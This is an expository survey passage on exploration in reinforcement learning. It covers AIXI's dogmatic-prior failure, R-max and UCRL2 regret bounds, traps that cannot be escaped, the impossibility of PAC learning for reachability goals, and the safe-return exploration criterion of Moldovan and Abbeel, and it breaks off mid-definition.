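AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It explores only when its prior makes exploring worthwhile, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a *dogmatic prior* that can keep it from exploring. For any computable default policy, such as "do nothing", this prior still gives every computable environment positive weight, but it puts most of the weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the default and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. AIXI with this prior keeps to the default as long as the default's expected value stays above a threshold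 ε, which can be arbitrarily small.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about its environment, an *open* world and a *punishing* world. In both, the default action gives a reward of 0.2 per step. Any other action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever in the open world and 0 per step forever in the punishing world. Leike and Hutter's construction gives the punishing world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the open world a weight of ε/(1 + ε), which are 0.9 and 0.1 when ε = 1/9.

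| | Open world (weight 0.1) | Punishing world (weight 0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Depart from it | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent keeps to the default and receives 0.2. Both hypotheses predict this reward, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at nine to one no matter how many steps it takes. If the world is open, the agent's regret grows by 0.8 per step and reaches 800 after a thousand steps. A single departure would show which hypothesis is true, but the agent will risk one only if the default's payoff falls below 0.1.

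This is a theorem showing what Kosoy called "Bayesian paranoia" in an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but not necessarily the value of actions it never takes. In pure prediction, the choice of reference computer matters little, because the predictor's beliefs don't affect the data it receives, and a different computer adds at most a constant number of errors. But AIXI's beliefs determine what it does and therefore what it sees, so a bad prior can keep it from getting the evidence that would correct it. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI sticks to a default policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly. It scores 1/3, while guessing by coin toss would score 1/2.

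Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic reference computer, which produces this prior, is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that programs translate between the dogmatic computer and some standard one with few extra bits doesn't help much. For ε = 1/9, the dogmatic computer needs at most four extra bits to run the standard computer's programs. The number needed in the other direction depends on how complex the default policy is, and "do nothing" is very simple. The requirement also leaves open which standard computer to choose.

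One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, because the prospect of zero reward forever can't deter it. AIXI with that horizon does succeed at sequence prediction. A Bayes-optimal agent is also strongly optimal if it considers only finite environments in which every mistake can be undone, and if it looks increasingly far ahead over time. Leike notes that if its horizon is fixed, a dogmatic prior can lock it into a particular policy even in those environments.

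### What happens to a goal

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers any event, including "the agent reaches its goal". Under their assumption, an agent that tries everything will either reach the goal or lose access to it, but the theorem doesn't determine which happens first. If each round of exploration has a 1% chance of reaching the goal and a 3% chance of destroying the agent, the agent reaches the goal first only a quarter of the time, even if a safe path exists. With the dogmatic prior, the goal can stay reachable forever, one action away, without the agent ever taking that action.

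The standard remedy for the second failure is to make the agent explore, which brings back the first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding an exploration component to AIXI, such as posterior sampling, as Leike and Hutter had suggested in general terms. But they had also warned that a weakly optimal agent of this kind must take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

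Some later work studies what caution can achieve in settings narrower than all computable environments. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and may decline to act when a single action could do irreparable harm. It proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how far it can go, then gives a cautious algorithm whose average regret vanishes for any fixed distribution of inputs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent on a choice between two arms that may contain a trap. The agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and ranks the arms by their worst-case value. This criterion works when there are only two families of worlds, one safe and one risky. It would be useless over all computable environments, because every action leads to hell in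 at least one of them and so has a worst-case value of 0.

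## A corridor where every mistake can be undone

An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to keep trying dangerous things. Its task is much easier if it knows that the environment has a fixed number of states, can see which one it is in, and can get back from wherever it goes. Researchers have proved guarantees about how fast an agent can learn in such environments, and the simplest algorithms that achieve them rely on optimism.

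### Forty facts to learn

A corridor has 20 cells in a row, with two buttons in each. One button moves the agent to the next cell, and the other sends it back to the first (or leaves it there if it is already in the first cell). Which button is which varies from cell to cell without any pattern. The forward button in the last cell gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the first cell. Nothing else gives a reward. The environment is communicating, since the agent can get from any cell to any other in at most 19 steps.

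An agent that presses buttons at random gets through only if it guesses right 20 times in a row, which happens once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. Most attempts end after a press or two, so the first reward takes about 2.1 million steps on average, and each extra cell doubles that number.

Now suppose the agent records what each button does. It has 40 facts to learn, two for each cell. A trip from the first cell that ends with the wrong button in cell k takes k steps. If the agent presses each wrong button once, those trips take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and one successful trip takes 20 more, so it knows the whole corridor after 230 steps. The random agent has to guess right in all 20 cells on the same trip, while this agent can learn the right button for one cell at a time.

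Researchers call this kind of environment a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses one to show that exploration can take exponentially long if the agent doesn't adapt it to what it has seen. A common method that doesn't adapt in this way is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. Until the agent gets its first reward in the corridor, it has seen only zeros, so its estimates give it no reason to prefer either button. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) discusses a very similar chain, where the number of observations an ε-greedy learner needs to reach the goal grows exponentially with the chain's length.

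In the corridor, it's obvious what to try next. In general, actions have random outcomes, the untried ones may be far away, and the agent gives up reward while it looks for them, so it needs a rule for when to explore and when to collect reward.

### E3 and R-max

Kearns and Singh (2002) gave such a rule in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* and proved that it finds near-optimal behaviour in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. In their algorithm, E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), an agent in an unfamiliar state takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action often enough, the state counts as known. E3 builds a model of the known states, with one extra state standing for all the others, and uses it to compute two plans. One maximises reward within the known states, and the other maximises the chance of leaving them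 within T steps.

Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of these plans is always useful. If the best policy in the true environment collects much more reward than any plan confined to known states, it must do so by leaving them. So some plan has a reasonable chance of leaving, and E3 can find it. But to choose between the two plans, E3 must be given the amount of reward the best policy collects. Without that value, the simplest version explores everything it can reach in reasonable time before it starts collecting reward.

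Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two plans with one:

1. Mark every action in every state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state that gives Rmax at every step from then on.
2. Compute the best plan for the next T steps in this model.
3. Follow the plan, recording each reward and each next state.
4. When the agent has tried an action K times in some state, mark it as known there and put the observed frequencies into the model. Then plan again.

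R-max always follows the best plan in its model. It explores without ever deciding to, because the model overrates unknown actions. Assuming the best about actions whose effects are unknown is called *optimism under uncertainty*. The idea was already familiar, and one textbook called a version of it a "simple trick". Brafman and Tennenholtz contributed a proof that it works.

If the agent knows that each button in the corridor always does the same thing, it can set K = 1. R-max then heads for the nearest untried button, because its model predicts more reward the sooner it reaches the imaginary state. It learns all 40 facts in exactly 230 steps, whatever order they come in. During those steps it collects one reward, while an agent that already knew the corridor would collect 11.5 on average. The loss is about ten rewards, and it stops growing once the agent has learned what every button does.

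The proof must allow for random outcomes, which makes K much larger. With N states, it sets K to about (4NT·Rmax/ε)³, where ε is the permitted error in the average reward and T is the number of steps the best policy needs to bring its average within ε of its long-run value. In the corridor the best average is 0.05. For ε = 0.01, T is 80 and K is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, so pressing buttons at random would be far quicker. The guarantee is useful only in longer corridors. With 100 cells and the same relative accuracy, trying every button K times takes at most about 10²⁸ steps, compared with 2.5 × 10³⁰ for random pressing. Kearns and Singh say their bounds for E3 are far too large for immediate practical use, but they thought the ideas behind the algorithm were promising.

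### Why each plan earns or learns

The central step in the R-max proof applies to any plan the algorithm makes. For simplicity, we assume that the known part of the model is exact.

1. The model is at least as generous as the true environment, so the average reward it predicts for its best plan is at least what the best policy could really earn over the next T steps.
2. The prediction can be wrong only if the agent takes an unknown action on the way. Even then, the average reward is wrong by at most Rmax.
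3. If the chance of taking an unknown action is p, the plan really earns at least the best possible average minus p·Rmax.

If Rmax = 1, either the plan comes within 0.01 of the best average, or the agent has at least a 1% chance of trying an unknown action in the next T steps. The agent can't keep trying unknown actions forever, because each one becomes known after K tries, so eventually only plans that earn well are left. In the corridor, the chance p of trying an unknown action is always 0 or 1, so the agent either has an exactly optimal plan or is certain to learn something.

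The agent doesn't need to know in advance which of the two will happen. Brafman and Tennenholtz use this to extend the result to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An opponent may be able to keep the agent away from unfamiliar positions, but the agent then stays in positions where its predictions are right and earns about what it expected to.

### UCRL2 and the diameter

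R-max ignores what it has seen of an action's outcomes until the Kth try, and then trusts the observed frequencies completely. UCRL2, the algorithm that Auer and colleagues introduced in their paper on regret bounds, reduces its optimism gradually:

1. For each action in each state, compute the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. Keep every environment that is still *plausible* given these figures. After n tries of an action, its true probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14S·log(2At/δ)/n), adding up the differences over all next states. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step and δ the permitted chance of failure. A similar margin applies to the rewards.
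3. Find the plausible environment in which an agent could earn the most, and a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. Follow that policy until the number of tries of some action in some state has doubled. Then go back to step 1.

For step 3, UCRL2 uses an extended form of value iteration. For each action, the planner also picks the most favourable probabilities that are still plausible, by moving as much probability as the margin allows from the least valuable states to the most valuable one. Quadrupling the number of tries halves the margin, so the planner has less room to do this as tries accumulate.

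The guarantee depends on the *diameter* D of the environment. For each pair of different states, some policy gets from one to the other fastest on average, and D is the longest of these expected travel times. In the corridor D = 19, which is how long it takes to walk from the first cell to the last. Going from cell 20 to cell 19 takes just as long, because the agent has to return to the start and walk forward 18 cells.

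The diameter D limits how much reward an agent can lose through a mistake. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that ends up in a bad state instead of a good one loses at most D on average, because it can travel to the good state and miss at most D steps' reward on the way. Auer and colleagues use this fact to bound how far apart the state values in UCRL2's optimistic model can be.

They measure regret over T steps as T times the best long-run average reward, minus what the learner collects. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

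34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ))

from any starting state and for any T > 1. This grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero. They calculate that the guarantees for E3 and R-max give T^(2/3) at best. Leaving out all constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 for a million steps.

The constants in the bound are large, however. For about the first 4.3 trillion steps in the corridor, with δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds the most the agent could have earned. The bound is this large because it must hold for the hardest environment with 20 states, two actions and a diameter of 19, and the corridor is an easy one.

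Auer and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20·log_A(S) and T is at least DSA, then for any algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least

0.015·√(D·S·A·T).

Their hard environment consists of pairs of states, one giving a reward of 0 per step and the other 1. Every action in a zero-reward state has the same small chance of taking the agent to the other state in the pair, except for one action whose chance is slightly higher. With 20 states and ten actions, that action is one of 40 candidates, and the agent needs a great many tries to tell it from the rest.

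For S = 20, A = 10, D = 30 and a trillion steps, the lower bound is about 1.2 million, while UCRL2's guarantee is about 360 billion. Part of the gap comes from the constants and the logarithm, and the rest is a factor of √(DS). Auer and colleagues guessed that the lower bound had the right dependence on D and S, and this guess shaped much of the later work.

### One cell with no way out

Suppose that the backward button in cell 10 leads to a side cell instead of the start, and that the side cell gives no reward and has no exit. An agent that knows the corridor can still follow the best policy, which never uses that button, and earn 1 every 20 steps. But D is now infinite, because no policy can get the agent from the side cell to any other cell. UCRL2's bound is therefore infinite too, so it gives the agent no guarantee.

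R-max with K = 1 almost always ends up in the side cell without collecting a reward. When it first reaches cell 10, it has tried neither button, and it picks the fatal one half the time. If it picks the other, it goes on to cell 11 and keeps trying new buttons until one sends it back to the start. It then tries the remaining buttons in order of distance and soon presses the one it skipped in cell 10. It collects one reward first only if it guesses right in all 11 cells from the tenth to the last, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048, and it never collects a second.

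| | Original corridor: steps to the first reward | With the side cell: steps until trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Random pressing | 2,097,150 on average | 2,048 on average |
| R-max with K = 1 | at most 230 | at most 75 |

The random agent also falls in, but takes much longer to get there. The other agent's efficiency, which was so valuable in the original corridor, now leaves it less time to do anything useful before it falls in.

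Optimism explains only part of this. On its first visit to cell 10, the agent faces the two-door problem again, and in the worse of the two cases no learner has more than a 50% chance of surviving. But an agent that sticks with the first forward button it finds in each cell takes that risk only once. If it survives, it earns 1 every 20 steps from then on. R-max goes back to try the other button because its model assigns that button a reward of 1 at *every* step, and this raises the risk from 50% to 100%. UCRL2 has the same weakness, since an environment in which the untried button yields 1 at every step remains plausible until the agent presses it.

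The theorem about R-max technically still holds. Brafman and Tennenholtz define the value of a policy as what it earns from the *worst* starting state. In the corridor with the side cell, that value is 0 for every policy, so R-max meets its target even while it sits in the trap. They defend the definition by arguing that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action the first time, and they add that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. Kearns and Singh offer the same definition for environments where the starting point matters. As an alternative, they require only that the agent ends up with a policy that is nearly optimal from the state it is then in, which a trapped agent also satisfies.

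Neither target is much use to someone who wants the reward. In experiments by Moldovan and Abbeel, R-max also gets stuck on a grid of heights.

Restarting the agent removes the problem, as it does with the two doors. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests learners on a pair of combination locks in which every wrong action leads to an inescapable sink. An agent that enters the sink loses only the rest of that episode, because the next one begins back at the start.

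### What later work has improved

Most of the progress since UCRL2 has been in closing the gap between the two bounds. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) replaced the diameter with a smaller quantity, the *bias span*, which is the largest difference in total long-run reward between any two starting states if the agent behaves optimally from both. In the original corridor, an agent that starts in the last cell is 19 steps ahead of one that starts in the first. At an average reward of 0.05 per step, that lead gives a bias span of 0.95, compared with a diameter of 19.

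Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time, needs no advance knowledge of the span, and has regret that matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound with the span in place of D. But the match holds only for very long runs. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, put the required length at S⁴⁰A²⁰ times the tenth power of the span, which for the corridor is about 7 × 10⁵⁷ steps, ignoring constants. Their own algorithm cuts this to about 15,000 steps if the agent knows the span in advance, and they prove that an agent without that knowledge must sometimes do worse.

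Their bound is also tighter in easy environments. When actions always have the same outcome, as in the corridor, it depends on T only through logarithms. This brings the general theory much closer to the record-keeping agent's loss, which stops growing at about ten rewards.

These advances still assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. REGAL and Boone and Zhang's algorithm require a *weakly communicating* environment, in which all states must be reachable from one another, except those that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The corridor with the side cell doesn't qualify, because an agent can stay in the corridor forever or leave it for good, depending on its actions. Because no regret guarantee can cover every environment, Bartlett and Tewari chose the loosest of the standard requirements.

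Other recent work has similar restrictions. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) studies regret that grows only with log T, and assumes that the process is communicating. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) lets the learner sample from a simulator, where a bad outcome does no harm, and leaves environments with several separate regions to future work. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which no policy can learn to do well, because the agent visits the decisive state only once. Its positive results assume weak communication.

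Zamir and colleagues have one guarantee that doesn't need this assumption. It concerns the γ-regret, which compares the learner's reward at each step with the best discounted value available from its current state. Plaut and colleagues reject this kind of comparison.

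## A goal that may or may not be reachable

An agent in the corridor knows that it can get from any cell to any other. Many other agents have one particular goal and unlimited time to reach it, but don't know whether what they are trying can ever work. Such an agent has to decide when to give up, and however much evidence it collects first, it may still give up too early.

### A stuck door and a side route

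An agent's goal lies behind a stuck door. Each push opens the door with probability p, which the agent doesn't know, and a failed push changes nothing. A side route leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a dead end, so the agent can take it only once. The agent cares only about whether it reaches the goal, not how long it takes.

If the chance p that a push works is 0, the agent's best option is the side route, which has a 50% chance of success. If p is one in a million, an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through eventually, after a million pushes on average. The side route makes the goal reachable in both worlds, but the agent can be certain of reaching it only in the second.

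Suppose the agent pushes 10,000 times and the door stays shut. If p is one in a million, the door had only about a 1% chance of opening by then, even in the world where it can open. The failed pushes are therefore almost as likely in that world as in the one where the door never opens. An agent that began by giving each world a probability of 50% now gives 49.75% to the world where the door can open.

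The chances of reaching the goal are as follows:

| Policy | p = 0 | p = one in a million | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the side route at once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Push 10,000 times, then take the side route | 50% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Push 10 million times, then take the side route | 50% | 99.998% | 50% |
| Push for ever | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Delay carries no penalty here, so an agent that pushes 10 million times first does at least as well in every column as one that takes the side route at once. But for any limit n on the number of pushes, if p is above 0 but much smaller than 1/n, the agent almost certainly gives up before the door opens and settles for 50% when it could have had 100%. An agent with no limit gets nothing if p is 0, because it never stops pushing.

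The best achievable chance of reaching the goal is 50% when p is 0 and 100% when p is above 0, and no single policy can match it in both cases. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to push forever or eventually take the side route, its chance is at most 25 percentage points below the best in any world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

### Why no number of samples is enough

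Learning theorists usually let the learner return to the start any number of times, and they judge only the policy it produces at the end. The usual standard is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a policy whose chance of success is within ε of the best. The number of samples it takes may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because those are unknown.

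Practice solves the two-door problem, but it no longer helps enough if both doors are stiff, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In one of their two worlds, each try of action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and each try of action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other world the actions are swapped. When nothing happens, the agent stays where it is. An agent that keeps taking the right action reaches the goal with certainty in either world, but until it has seen one of the actions do something, it can only guess which is right. The chance of seeing this within N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. For δ below 1/2, a PAC learner therefore needs at least

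N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

tries. With δ = 0.1, that is 1.6 million tries if p is one in a million and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. The number grows without limit as p approaches 0, so whatever N the designer settles on, it is too small for some environment. Better exploration wouldn't help, because the proof also covers learners that can sample any action in any state without travelling there.

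Yang and colleagues extend the result to goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay upright". They prove that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met it. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the goal" don't. They also ran existing learning algorithms on the two worlds with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

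Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for goals of the form "always stay safe", and their proof adapts to reaching a goal. They connect this to a lack of *robustness*: a slight error in the model loses a planner only a little discounted reward, but it can ruin a plan when time is unlimited. In their proof, the agent must choose one of two places to stay for ever. One is perfectly safe, and the other has a tiny chance of disaster at each step, which makes disaster certain in the long run. A learner that spends 10,000 steps in each place will probably see no difference. In the stuck-door example, an error of one millionth in one entry of the model makes the difference between a 50% and a 100% chance of success.

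### Assuming a smallest probability

One repair is to assume that every transition that can happen at all has at least some known probability p_min. A long run of failures then becomes real evidence. If the door can open, the chance that it stays shut for n pushes is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. After

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

failed pushes, the agent can conclude that the door is sealed, with at most a probability δ of drawing that conclusion about a door that opens. For δ = 0.05, this takes 299 pushes if p_min is 1% and about three million if p_min is one in a million.

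Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use this test in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* to decide whether an agent that is going in circles is really stuck. They consider the assumption fairly light because engineers often know such a bound. Chemists, for example, typically know limits on reaction rates. But if the assumption is wrong and the door's p is below p_min, the agent may give up on a door that would have opened, and its failed pushes give it no reason to suspect the mistake.

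Ashok and colleagues tried their algorithm on 16 benchmark problems, some of them games against an opponent. The algorithm produces an interval that, with high confidence, contains the best achievable chance of success. Given only p_min, it produced an interval narrower than 0.1 after 30 minutes on six problems. On five others, the interval still ran from 0 to 1, which gives no information. This was still a large advance over an earlier method based on the same assumption, which would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps before it could revise its first estimate on a problem with just 272 states.

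The results improved greatly when the algorithm was also given the number of different outcomes each action has. It then got the interval below 0.1 on 14 of the 16 problems within six minutes. The stuck door shows why this information helps. If the agent knows that a push has two possible outcomes, it knows that p isn't 0, so it can plan to keep pushing until the door opens.

A learner that doesn't know p_min can guess it and keep lowering the guess. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do this in stages:

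1. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2^k. It also sets both the permitted error and the permitted failure probability to 1/2^k.
2. It practises long enough to meet those targets if the assumption is true, and produces a policy.
3. It moves on to stage k + 1, with a lower guess and stricter targets.

At some stage the assumption becomes true, and it stays true from then on. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 the algorithm fails in only finitely many stages. The policies also eventually become exactly optimal. The algorithm chooses from a finite number of policies, so there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best, and the permitted error eventually becomes smaller than that gap.

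This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because the algorithm can't detect when it has reached the decisive stage. If p for the stuck door is one in a million, the guess first becomes true at stage 20, but only someone who knows p can work that out. A user who stops the algorithm at any stage has no guarantee about the policy it has just produced.

In practice the wait may be short. Across nine benchmarks, the policy's success rate settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's interval for the best success probability began to close only around stage 16, so the learner had a good policy long before it could show that the policy was good. The wait can be much longer in the worst case. For ten states, two actions and probabilities in whole tenths, the formula given by Palasamudram and colleagues guarantees a gap between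 policies of only about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the permitted error doesn't fall below that until stage 193.

### Deadlines and discounting

Another option is to change what counts as success by adding a deadline. Suppose the agent has to reach the goal within 10,000 steps, and the side route takes one step. For any p below 1/2, the agent should push until one step is left and then take the side route. It succeeds 50% of the time if the door is sealed and 50.5% if p is one in a million, and no policy does better in either world. The agent therefore doesn't need to know which world it is in. Goals with a fixed deadline also pass the test of Yang and colleagues, so they are PAC-learnable. But in the second world, an agent that could have reached the goal with certainty without a deadline now fails almost half the time, because the designer's deadline is much shorter than the million pushes the door takes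 to open on average.

Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp cutoff. If reaching the goal at step t is worth γᵗ, an agent that knows p should push only when

p > (1 − γ) / (2 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the threshold is just under 1%. To make pushing worthwhile when p is one in a million, the designer has to set γ to about 0.999999, which requires knowing roughly what p is. Alur and colleagues find the same problem in published methods that translate LTL goals into discounted reward. These methods preserve the best policy if γ is high enough, but how high depends on the unknown transition probabilities. They also prove that no translation of a broad type can turn "always stay safe" into discounted reward and guarantee that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the original goal.

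### Limiting how long success takes

In *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) let the user limit the length of successful attempts. They define a policy's *expected conditional distance* as its average number of steps to the goal, counting an attempt that never gets there as 0. The usual expected travel time counts such an attempt as infinite, so the side route has an infinite expected travel time but an expected conditional distance of 1/2. Pushing forever has an expected conditional distance of one million if p is one in a million.

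The user chooses a limit ℓ, and the learner must come within ε of the best policy whose distance is at most ℓ. The algorithm works outward from the start:

1. It tries every action in the starting state many times and records where each one leads.
2. It looks for an unexplored state that some policy can reach with probability at least ε/(7n) within 6ℓ/ε steps, where n is the number of states. It goes there and tries every action in that state too.
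3. When no such state is left, it plans in the model it has built, counting any move into unexplored territory as a failure.

The algorithm can safely ignore the unexplored states, because a policy that often succeeded by going through them would need so many steps that its distance would exceed ℓ.

Suppose p is one in a million and the user sets ℓ to 1,000. An agent that pushes 2,000 times and then takes the side route has a distance of about 1,000 and succeeds 50.1% of the time. To require the learner to match an agent that pushes forever, the user must set ℓ to at least a million. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples in the guarantee grows as ℓ³, so raising ℓ from 1,000 to a million multiplies it by a billion.

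Some growth with ℓ is unavoidable. Svoboda and colleagues prove this by putting two doors, one of them a trap, at the end of a walk that takes ℓ − 1 steps on average. Until the learner reaches the doors, it can only guess which one to choose. When ℓ is a million, any learner has at least a 5% chance of producing a bad policy about 450,000 times. Even a small environment can require a large ℓ. If each step along a chain of 21 states succeeds half the time and otherwise sends the agent back to the start, reaching the far end takes more than a million steps on average.

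Svoboda and colleagues stress that ℓ expresses what the user wants, whereas p_min is an assumption about the environment. This is an advantage because the guarantee holds in any environment. But the guarantee covers the best policy overall only if ℓ is large enough, and the user can't check that without knowing the environment. In effect, ℓ also sets a deadline. If a policy's distance is at most ℓ, the chance that it reaches the goal after more than 4ℓ/ε steps is at most ε/4. For ℓ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 40,000 steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends the idea to two-player games. It shows that a pair of algorithms that can PAC-learn goals with a deadline can also PAC-learn goals with a limit on expected conditional distance.

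### Every goal within L steps

An agent may also explore before anyone has given it a goal. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) study a learner that ignores reward and learns to find its way around, and they measure how much exploration it needs. The learner can reset itself to a starting state. It has to find every state that is *incrementally reachable* within L steps, meaning that it can get there from the starting state in at most L steps on average, travelling only through states it can already reach in this way. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) keep this setting and require the learner to find a nearly optimal route to each of these states.

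The limit L determines when the learner stops trying. With L = 1,000, a door that opens on average once in 100 pushes is in range, but the learner may treat one that opens once in a million pushes as sealed.

The requirement to travel through states already within reach makes no difference if actions always have the same result. Every state on a shortest route is closer to the start than the goal is, so the agent can learn the route one state at a time. But if the results depend on chance, a goal can be close even though every route to it passes through states that the agent will hardly ever visit twice.

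For example, suppose each trip begins with 20 coin tosses, one per step, that send the agent into one of about a million (2²⁰) corridors. Each corridor has ten cells with two buttons each, and its own pattern of right buttons. Pressing the right button in every cell leads to the same goal in all corridors, and pressing a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. An agent that knows every pattern reaches the goal in 30 steps on every trip. But getting into one particular corridor takes about two million steps on average, even if the agent resets after every unwanted toss. So for L = 30, the goal is within L steps but not incrementally reachable.

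An agent that starts without the patterns sees only one corridor per trip, and it must learn the patterns of about 400,000 corridors before it can reach the goal in 60 steps on average, twice what the informed agent needs. One more coin toss adds a single step to the informed agent's trip but doubles the number of corridors, so the learning time grows exponentially with L. Lim and Auer's learner doesn't have this problem because it isn't required to find such goals.

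### States that may not be reachable at all

When an agent can't reset and its reward counts while it learns, it loses reward on every attempt to reach a state that may be unreachable. The designer's list of states may include some that no policy can reach, and the agent can't distinguish these from states that are merely hard to reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) addresses this problem.

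Suppose an agent in a room can rest, for a reward of 1/2, or push a door, for a reward of 0. The list of states includes a room beyond the door, but the door is sealed. As in the corridor with the side cell, UCRL2 has no useful guarantee here, and it also behaves badly. However often it has tried an action, its margin of error still allows a small chance that the action leads to the other room, where the agent might get a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Over an unlimited future, even a tiny chance of getting there is enough, so UCRL2 estimates that resting and pushing could each earn a long-run average of 1.

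UCRL2 then chooses the action that seems to lose the least reward before getting through. Each push gives up 1 compared with the imagined reward and each rest gives up 1/2, so pushing looks better whenever its margin of error is more than twice as wide. This happens when the agent has pushed less than a quarter as often as it has rested. As a result, it spends about a fifth of its time pushing a sealed door, for as long as it runs. Over a million steps, its regret is about 100,000.

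The agent can instead push less and less often, but then it has to decide how quickly to cut back. Suppose it pushes about 10 ln T times in the first T steps. If the door is sealed, its regret after a million steps is only 69. But if the door opens once in a thousand pushes and leads to a reward of 1 at every step, the agent doesn't make its thousandth push until about step 10⁴³. An agent that pushes √T times makes its thousandth push within a million steps, and if the door is sealed, its regret by then is 500.

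## A rover that must always be able to return

An agent that pushes a sealed door wastes time but can stop whenever it likes, whereas one that drives down a slope too steep to climb can't undo the move. A planetary rover may make either mistake, since it has to explore ground that nobody has mapped in detail. Moldovan and Abbeel proposed letting such an agent explore freely as long as it would probably be able to get home from wherever it is. People learn dangerous skills in much the same way. A novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely if the machine is shut down, and a skier avoids a valley that has no lift.

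### A grid of hidden heights

Moldovan and Abbeel's first test is a grid in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can try to move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and if the next square is too high, it stays where it is. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the squares around it. Under its prior, the unseen heights are independent, and each is equally likely to be any of the five values.

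The agent therefore knows the rule for moving but not all the heights, and the transition function depends on both. It can see the square it is heading for, so it always knows whether its next move will work, but it may not know whether it can get back. If two neighbouring squares have random heights, there is a 48% chance that the agent can cross between them in only one direction. This is often harmless, because there may be another route back. But a square of height 1 is a pit if all eight of its neighbours have a height of at least 3, which happens (3/5)⁸ = 1.7% of the time, and several low squares together can form a larger pit.

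R-max, which treats unfamiliar actions as if they led to the highest possible reward, does badly here. Moldovan and Abbeel adapted it to the grid by making the bonus for each move proportional to the number of unseen squares the move would reveal. On two of their example maps, the adapted explorer drops into a place it can't climb out of while part of the map is still unseen. On one of these maps, this happens on its third move.

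### The chance of getting home

A rule that demanded a certain return would be too strict for most real machines, since there is nearly always a small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks them. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a *safety level* δ, such as 0.98. An outward policy π_o is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy π_r such that

E_β E_{s₀, π_o} [ E_{S_T, π_r} [B] ] ≥ δ.

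The parts are easiest to read from the inside out:

- B is 1 if the agent gets back to its home state s₀ and 0 if it never does, so the expected value of B is the probability of getting back.
- T is the time at which someone recalls the agent, and S_T is the state it is in at that moment. The inner expectation is the agent's chance of getting home from there if it follows π_r.
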